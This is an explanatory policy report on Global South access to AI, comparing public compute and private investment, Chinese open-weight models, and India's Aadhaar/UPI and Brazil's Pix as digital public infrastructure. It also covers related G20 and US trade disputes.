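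Regional lenders have moved faster. In October 2026 the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme began carrying out their AI 10 Billion Initiative in five countries, according to *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026). But the initiative does not help Haiti or Nepal. The Secretary-General warned in 2025 that even if a planned $60 billion African fund reached the whole continent, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might get nothing from the financing announced by then.

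### Public computing or private investment

Some campaigners want public institutions to own the computing hardware used for AI. The *Joint statement* (2026) of two civil society coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, called on governments at the Dialogue to invest in "global public compute". The coalitions argue that a handful of American and Chinese companies control more than 90 per cent of the world's AI data-centre capacity. The Group had described the controlling companies and countries as "mainly from the North", but a text agreed with China was unlikely to name Chinese ones. Under the coalitions' proposal, countries would contribute according to their responsibility and means, a principle borrowed from climate agreements. This resembles the "CERN for AI" described in Bot Populi, named after the European physics laboratory whose member states share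 its costs roughly in proportion to their national income.

A shared facility would let a university in Malawi train a model on machines that Malawi could never afford or keep busy alone. The chips would also stand idle less often than if every country bought its own. But CERN, a shared physics laboratory, costs its members more than a billion Swiss francs a year, and the Global Fund has not yet raised a billion dollars. The host country could also block access in a dispute, and a health ministry that used the facility would have to send patient records abroad. A shared facility is therefore better suited to research and training than to daily public services.

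Business groups such as the International Chamber of Commerce usually want governments to attract private investment instead, with predictable rules and free movement of data across borders. Companies already have the chips and the engineers, and a government that attracts them does not have to find the capital. But this approach works best where there are already customers, so it may bring a data centre to Kenya or Viet Nam but is unlikely to bring one to South Sudan. The Secretary-General found that returns in tier 0 and tier 1 countries are often too low for private investors, and recommended a small amount of local compute plus rented cloud services, funded by taxes, aid or philanthropy.

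The Group asks for computing capacity and for public and international money, but it has not taken a position on who should own the machines.

### China as a supplier

Many governments face a choice between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese models, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). The best-known Chinese models include Alibaba's Qwen and those of DeepSeek. A ministry can download one now without asking the Chinese government, the Group or anyone else. This makes Chinese companies the most likely suppliers of what the Group requested in May, although the Group addressed its demands for transfer mainly to developed countries.

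China also offers training. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai has taught officials and researchers from developing countries and supported a summer school for BRICS members, according to Fudan University's *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立，中国这一中心牵头筹备* (2026). The university is describing its own work, and gives no figures on what the students did afterwards. The centre's role at the UN is easier to verify. On 5 July 2026, the day before the Dialogue, institutions from 19 countries and organisations formed a UN-backed network for AI capacity-building, with plans for common courses and wider use of open computing and data. The Fudan centre led the preparations with institutions from Senegal and India, and took the lead on the interim secretariat and the rules.

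Twelve days later Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The guests included the president of Kazakhstan and the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand (World Artificial Intelligence Conference, 2026). *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) reports that China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization the same month, with 29 signatory countries. Even if all 29 belonged to the Group, they would be less than a quarter of its members. China wants to build an alternative set of institutions for AI governance, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. But it still works with the UN. Guterres spoke at the opening in Shanghai, and China has nominated a centre for the UN network. A developing country can take courses from both China and the UN, and has little reason to choose between them while the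 courses are free.

China itself restricts the flow of some technologies, although the Group's criticism of such measures in May 2026 was also made in China's name. In 2020 the Chinese government added some AI technologies, including personalised recommendation based on data analysis, to the list of those that companies may export only with a licence.

### Dependence and misuse

A country that uses open-weight models can still depend on their supplier, which may stop publishing new ones. Models become outdated quickly, and a ministry that has trained its staff and built its software around one family of models will want the next version. The supplier's choices also remain in the weights. For example, Chinese rules require public chatbots to respect official positions, and a downloaded Chinese model may keep avoiding certain subjects. The ministry also still needs chips, which come from a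 few companies in a few countries.

But the alternative is usually a hosted service, which makes the country more dependent on the supplier. The company can raise its price, replace the model overnight or cut off a whole country, none of which it can do to a copy on the ministry's own server. If the ministry has the skills, it can also change what it dislikes in the model. In 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to answer questions that the original avoided. Open weights therefore seem clearly better than a subscription for limiting dependence, provided that the country has people who can run and adapt them. Without such people, it will hire a company, possibly the supplier.

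Misuse is a harder problem. A company that hosts a model can block someone who uses it for fraud and can correct a dangerous fault for everybody at once, but a developer that has published the weights can do neither. It can ask people to delete their copies, but a criminal won't. Users can also remove a model's safety training with further training, much as Perplexity removed DeepSeek's evasions. Local control doesn't answer this objection, because a supplier that can't switch off a ministry's model can't switch off a fraudster's either.

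The risk of giving wide access to a model depends on what the model can do. A model that helps nurses look up treatments adds little to what a criminal can already find, but one that is good at finding software flaws could do serious damage, especially in countries with few specialists to repair them. Developers could hold back the most capable models or release them in stages, but then somebody has to decide who gets access and when. At the General Assembly in September 2026, Pakistan supported calls to pace the most advanced AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", according to *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026). The Group has not said in its statements on the Dialogue what should happen when a safeguard limits access. In May it called voluntary approaches insufficient against systemic risks and also asked for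 wider access to models.

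## What do India and Brazil advocate, and how well have their own systems worked?

India and Brazil belong to the Group, but they advocate much more than it has agreed on. The Group named DPI in only one of its five statements on the Dialogue. India and Brazil each have an instant-payment network that handles billions of payments a month, and they cite these networks when asking other governments to treat digital systems, and increasingly AI, as public infrastructure.

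### Aadhaar and UPI

Aadhaar is a 12-digit number that a government agency, the Unique Identification Authority of India, issues to residents after recording their fingerprints, irises and faces. The agency has issued about 1.4 billion of these numbers. Banks, ministries and other approved bodies use the system to verify people's identities, and did so about 2.2 billion times in August 2025.

Aadhaar and UPI are linked through bank accounts. A street vendor can open an account with her Aadhaar number and a fingerprint, because the Aadhaar agency sends the bank her verified name and address. She then connects the account to an app on her phone and chooses a PIN. Her customers pay by scanning a printed code, and UPI passes the payment from their banks to hers without checking anyone's Aadhaar. A separate directory links Aadhaar numbers to accounts, so a ministry can pay a welfare grant without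 asking for the recipient's bank details.

UPI handled 24.72 billion payments in November 2026, 21 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Free Press Journal's *Scan, Pay, Repeat! India's UPI Transactions Surge 21%* (2026). That is 824 million a day, or more than one for every two Indians. Most of these payments are small. UPI carried 86.7 per cent of India's payments by number in the first half of 2026 but only 9.6 per cent by value, according to central bank figures in IANS's *UPI accounts for 86.7 pc of India's payment transaction volumes* (2026). The average payment was 1,297 rupees (around 14 dollars), down from 1,848 in 2021, so people seem to be using UPI increasingly for everyday purchases.

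The National Payments Corporation of India, a non-profit company owned by banks, runs the UPI network under the central bank's supervision. Most customers see only a private app. PhonePe, which Walmart controls, and Google Pay handle around four-fifths of all UPI payments. In 2020 the corporation announced that no app could handle more than 30 per cent of payments, but it has repeatedly postponed enforcing the limit.

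### What India offers other countries

In 2023 India used its G20 presidency to present DPI as something any country could build. The G20's digital ministers agreed on a description of it, and India set up an online repository where governments share tools and experience. The G20's *Digital Economy Working Group Chair’s Statement* (2025) still described DPI similarly, as secure and interoperable systems that "can be built on open standards". It also called DPI "an evolving concept" that countries may adapt or call by another name, wording close to the Compact's "multiple models".

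India offers other countries MOSIP, open-source identity software that a university in Bangalore developed and that the Philippines and Morocco have used. MOSIP is a digital public good that any government can download, unlike Aadhaar, India's own identity system. A country that wants India's help building a payments network modelled on UPI has to negotiate for it. The international arm of India's payments corporation has signed agreements to provide this help to the central banks of Namibia and Peru.

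India has extended the same argument to AI. In 2024 the government approved the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme worth about 1.25 billion dollars. Private companies own the chips, and the state pays part of the rent for approved start-ups, universities and public bodies. By the end of 2025 the scheme had signed up about 38,000 chips, at an average of roughly 65 rupees (75 US cents) per chip an hour. At that price, the two chips a health ministry needs for a 70-billion-parameter model would cost about 13,000 dollars a year, compared with 35,000 at the two dollars an hour assumed earlier. But the subsidy is for users in India, so it doesn't help a ministry in Malawi.

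One start-up, Sarvam AI, received 4,096 of the chips, more than a tenth of the pool, for six months to train models in Indian languages. This suggests how quickly model training can use up shared compute. The government also runs AIKosh, a library of several thousand datasets, and Bhashini, a set of translation and speech tools for the 22 languages listed in India's constitution. Other countries could copy the datasets and language tools more cheaply than the chip pool, although they would have to collect recordings and texts in their own languages.

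### The New Delhi declaration

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, where participants adopted a declaration. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) reproduces it in full. The participants wrote that open-source AI applications "and other accessible AI approaches, where appropriate" can help spread AI systems across sectors. The quoted phrase covers proprietary services too, if they are cheap enough. The participants also wrote that they "take note of" the Global AI Impact Commons, a voluntary platform for sharing and repeating successful uses of AI. A country can find working examples there, but nobody has promised it a model or the computers to run them.

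The New Delhi Declaration doesn't mention DPI, which India had spent three years promoting, and uses the word "voluntary" ten times, though the Group had found that word unacceptable in the Compact. The weak wording did attract signatures. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) quotes the Indian minister's count of 86 countries and two international organisations. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined soon afterwards, according to TV BRICS's *Representatives of 91 countries and international organisations sign AI Impact Summit declaration*. The United States and China both endorsed it. Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

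### Pix

Brazil's central bank launched Pix in November 2020. It owns and runs the network and writes its rules. A payer enters the recipient's "key", such as a phone number or tax number, or scans a code, and the money arrives within seconds, at any hour. Pix is free for individuals. Banks may charge businesses, but economists at the Bank for International Settlements put the average cost to merchants in 2022 at about 0.2 per cent of a payment, against more than 1 per cent for debit cards and about 2 per cent for credit cards.

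Brazilians made about 64 billion Pix payments in 2024, or about 300 per person, compared with about 120 per person on India's UPI. UPI is the larger network, but Pix is more a part of daily life, partly because Brazil is richer and more of its people already had bank accounts and smartphones.

| | UPI | Pix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owner and operator | A non-profit company that banks own | The central bank |
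| Duty to join | No comparable rule | Institutions with more than 500,000 accounts |
| Who serves the customer | Mainly two large private apps | Mainly banks and financial technology companies |
| Cost to merchants | No fee on ordinary payments; the state compensates banks | A fee, usually well below that for cards |
| General data protection law | Passed in 2023 | In force since 2020 |

Private firms have a role in both countries' systems, but a larger one in India. The two countries differ more on data protection. Brazil's general data protection law took effect two months before Pix started and covers public bodies, with exceptions such as national security. India had enrolled more than a billion people in Aadhaar before it had a general data protection law. India's 2023 act allows the government to exempt its own agencies, and the November 2025 rules gave organisations up to 18 months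 to comply with most duties.

### Brazil's case in the G20 and BRICS

Brazil presents digital policy mainly as a way to reduce inequality. During its G20 presidency in 2024, digital ministers meeting in Maceió stressed equitable AI. That year the government also announced a national AI plan worth 23 billion reais (about 4 billion dollars), which included a more powerful public supercomputer. Think tanks advising the presidency wanted stricter conditions on DPI. Research ICT Africa's *RIA offers DPI insight in the T20 Communiqué and Implementation Roadmaps* (2024) summarises a paper's argument that unregulated DPI could entrench corporate power and isolate people still offline.

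In November 2024 India, Brazil and South Africa, as the past, current and next presidents of the G20, issued the G20 Troika's *Declaration on Digital Public Infrastructure, AI and Data for Governance*. They favoured systems that are "open, modular, interoperable and scalable", a "technology neutral approach", and AI models trained on data that represent different languages and cultures. They wanted "fair and equitable principles for data governance", but also protection for companies' intellectual property and confidential information. The declaration doesn't use the words "open-source" or "sovereignty", and a company selling a closed system with open connections to other software could accept all its principles.

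Eight months later, in Rio de Janeiro, Brazil and India signed the BRICS leaders' statement on AI governance, which took a different approach. It supported open-source AI and made digital sovereignty and the right to development central, according to *BRICS pivotal in formulating AI rules* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily. The difference probably reflects the audience more than a change of mind. The three G20 presidents wanted endorsements from other G20 countries, whereas BRICS includes China and Russia, which have long insisted on state control over digital policy.

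India chaired BRICS in 2026 and achieved modest results. In May, divisions over the Iran war kept the foreign ministers from agreeing on a joint statement (Backer, 2026, *Chair’s Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers’ Meeting*). India instead issued a document that supported stronger DPI and called for carrying out the Rio statement on AI (The Mainstream, *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity*). In July, members signed an agreement to cooperate on standards, which China Daily describes as their first joint step into international AI standard-setting. At the New Delhi summit in September, the leaders recognised AI's "immense opportunities" for growth and sustainable development (Zhang, 2026, *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*).

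### Who has gained, and who has been shut out

World Bank surveys found that the share of Indian adults with an account rose from 35 per cent in 2011 to 80 per cent in 2017. Indian officials often credit DPI, and Aadhaar did make accounts cheaper to open, but the government was also running a campaign to give every household an account, so the two effects are hard to separate. Nearly half of the accounts in 2017 had been inactive for a year. UPI gave people more reason to use them. Alok, Ghosh, Kulkarni and Puri (*Open Banking and Digital Payments*, 2024) studied records of consumer loans across India and found that where people adopted UPI heavily, lending grew by 4 per cent to first-time borrowers and by 8 per cent to people with poor credit records. Lenders can use payment records to see that a vendor with no credit history has a steady income.

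Brazil's central bank counted 71.5 million people who had made no electronic transfer in the year before Pix launched and had used Pix by the end of 2022. This is evidence that people took up a new service, but not that all of them had lacked bank accounts, since many had accounts and paid in cash.

The best evidence on biometric identity comes from two large experiments by the economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar, whose results differ. In the first, Andhra Pradesh introduced biometric smartcards for wage and pension payments in random order across 157 sub-districts with 19 million people. The cards predated Aadhaar's wide use but worked on a similar principle. Money lost between the treasury and workers on a public employment scheme fell by about 41 per cent, and the workers' earnings from the scheme rose by 24 per cent. Officials continued to pay people who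 had no card.

The second experiment tested Jharkhand's requirement that people authenticate with Aadhaar to collect subsidised food at ration shops. The economists compared randomly chosen areas in a programme with 15 million beneficiaries. The requirement alone did not reduce theft, and people who had not already linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card lost 10 per cent of their benefits on average. The state later used the electronic records to cut deliveries to shops that should have had grain left over. This reduced theft a great deal, but many shops passed part of the cut on to customers. In related work, the economists examined a sample of ration cards that Jharkhand had cancelled and found that nearly nine in ten belonged to real households.

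The two states used similar technology, so the difference probably lies in what happened to people when it failed. India's government replies that nobody should lose a benefit this way. In 2017 the Aadhaar agency instructed officials to accept another proof of identity when authentication fails. The government also points to savings from paying benefits directly and removing false claimants, which a 2025 estimate put at 3.48 trillion rupees, about 40 billion dollars. But cancelling a card saves the same amount whether the cardholder was fictitious or a real person who hadn't linked an Aadhaar number, so the estimate cannot show how much of the saving came from stopping fraud.

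Privacy failures have been easier to document than their consequences. In 2018 a reporter for The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, paid 500 rupees for a login that showed the names and addresses behind Aadhaar numbers. The agency that runs Aadhaar said nobody had accessed the biometric records, and it filed a police complaint that named the reporter. Later that year the Supreme Court upheld Aadhaar for welfare but struck down the provision that let private companies demand it. In July 2025 Brazilian authorities disclosed that intruders had seen Pix registration data for about 11 million people through a system that courts use. The authorities stressed, fairly, that no passwords or balances had leaked, but a criminal who knows someone's name, bank and account number can impersonate the bank more convincingly.

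### Does DPI widen access to AI?

None of these studies measured access to AI. DPI may well improve it, since AI services can build on the same systems. India's best example is Kisan e-Mitra, a chatbot that answers farmers' questions in 11 languages about an income-support scheme and had handled more than nine million queries by 2025. It draws on Bhashini's language tools and on a list of beneficiaries that the government checks with Aadhaar, so a farmer can ask why her own payment is late. But this count doesn't show how many answers were right, or how many farmers would otherwise have got the information from a call centre.

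Most Indians who use AI did not come to it through India's digital public infrastructure. OpenAI's chief executive said in February 2026 that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in India. They needed a phone, a data connection and a free account, none of which requires Aadhaar or UPI. UPI does help people pay for AI services. When OpenAI launched a cheaper subscription in India in 2025, it accepted UPI, so people without a credit card could subscribe.

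Brazil's payment network, Pix, reached most adults within a few years, but it doesn't produce training data in indigenous languages or supply universities with chips. To show that DPI itself widens access to AI, researchers would need to compare similar districts that received identity or data-exchange systems at different times, and measure who used AI services and whether the services helped them. India's gradual introduction of new services would allow such a study.

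### US objections in the G20

South Africa tried to turn the DPI agenda into an agreed G20 text in September 2025. Research ICT Africa's *Building camels, not horses* (2025), an account by an organisation that advised the presidency, describes four days of line-by-line negotiation in Cape Town. The United States did not attend in person, but told the others by video that it disagreed with much of the text and that South Africa should issue it in its own name. The rest agreed on a declaration, but the US representative blocked it at the ministers' meeting on 29 September, so it became a chair's statement.

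The text that the United States rejected was mild. It supported open-source AI if the models were "safe, secure and trustworthy", called for more models in local languages, and described open data as a public good. Each time it mentioned technology transfer, it added "on voluntary and mutually agreed terms", the caveats that the Group had opposed in the Compact. Research ICT Africa reports that negotiators had already diluted passages on human rights and marginalised communities. The US refusal therefore deprived developing countries of an endorsement, but not of money or technology.

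In November 2025, all G20 members except the United States and Argentina backed a leaders' declaration in Johannesburg, according to Reuters' *G20 declaration in defiance of US marks rare victory for multilateralism* (2025). The declaration called for DPI and capacity-building, as the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* notes. But the United States took over the presidency for 2026 and would probably keep only the leaders' summit and the finance meetings, according to a commentary in Gulf Times. India and Brazil could then no longer rely on the forum where they had done most to promote DPI.

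### The trade complaint against Pix

The trade dispute with the US has harmed Brazil more than the diplomatic one. In July 2025 the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) opened an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows it to retaliate against unreasonable or discriminatory foreign practices that burden US commerce. On 15 July 2026 it imposed a 25 per cent tariff on certain Brazilian goods (USTR, 2026). Its grounds included electronic payments, deforestation and court orders against social media companies, so nobody can tell how much of the tariff is due to Pix. Still, according to the Atlantic Council, this is the first Section 301 case to centre on a country's own payment system.

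The United States objects that Brazil's central bank regulates the payments market while competing in it with American card companies through Pix. *USTR finds certain Brazilian practices in six issue areas actionable* (2026), a summary of the US findings by the law firm Crowell & Moring, covers the requirements that large institutions join Pix and display it prominently.

The Government of Brazil responds in its *Comments on the Notice of Determination Concerning Action Pursuant to Section 301* (2026) that Pix is open to qualifying companies of any nationality and that most participants joined voluntarily. Google Pay was at one point the largest company initiating Pix payments for customers, and Visa had obtained authorisation to operate in the system. Brazil also points out that the US Federal Reserve runs its own instant-payment service, FedNow, while also regulating banks.

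Brazil has the better case on discrimination, since USTR identified no rule that treats American companies worse than Brazilian ones. The FedNow comparison is weaker, because American banks can choose whether to join. A regulator that makes its own product compulsory has an advantage over private competitors, Brazilian or foreign. But compulsion also helped Pix spread so fast, since a new payment network is of little use until most people's banks are on it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) supported some of the findings but preferred negotiated reforms to tariffs.

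The dispute continued on 25 November 2026, when USTR proposed a further 10 per cent tariff on Brazilian aircraft, which it had exempted in July, and higher tariffs on sugar. A public hearing will follow on 14 January 2027. The Brazilian government promised not to "give in to this kind of threat" in a statement reproduced in full in a partisan account, *Trump Weaponizes Tariffs Against PIX, Brazil's Instant Payment System* (Panamerican Dispatch, 2026). Colombia's president had responded to earlier US criticism by calling for Pix to spread across Latin America (The Rio Times, 2026). Governments that copy Pix's compulsory rules now risk a similar complaint, which would be harder to withstand for a country that sends a larger share of its exports to the United States than Brazil does.
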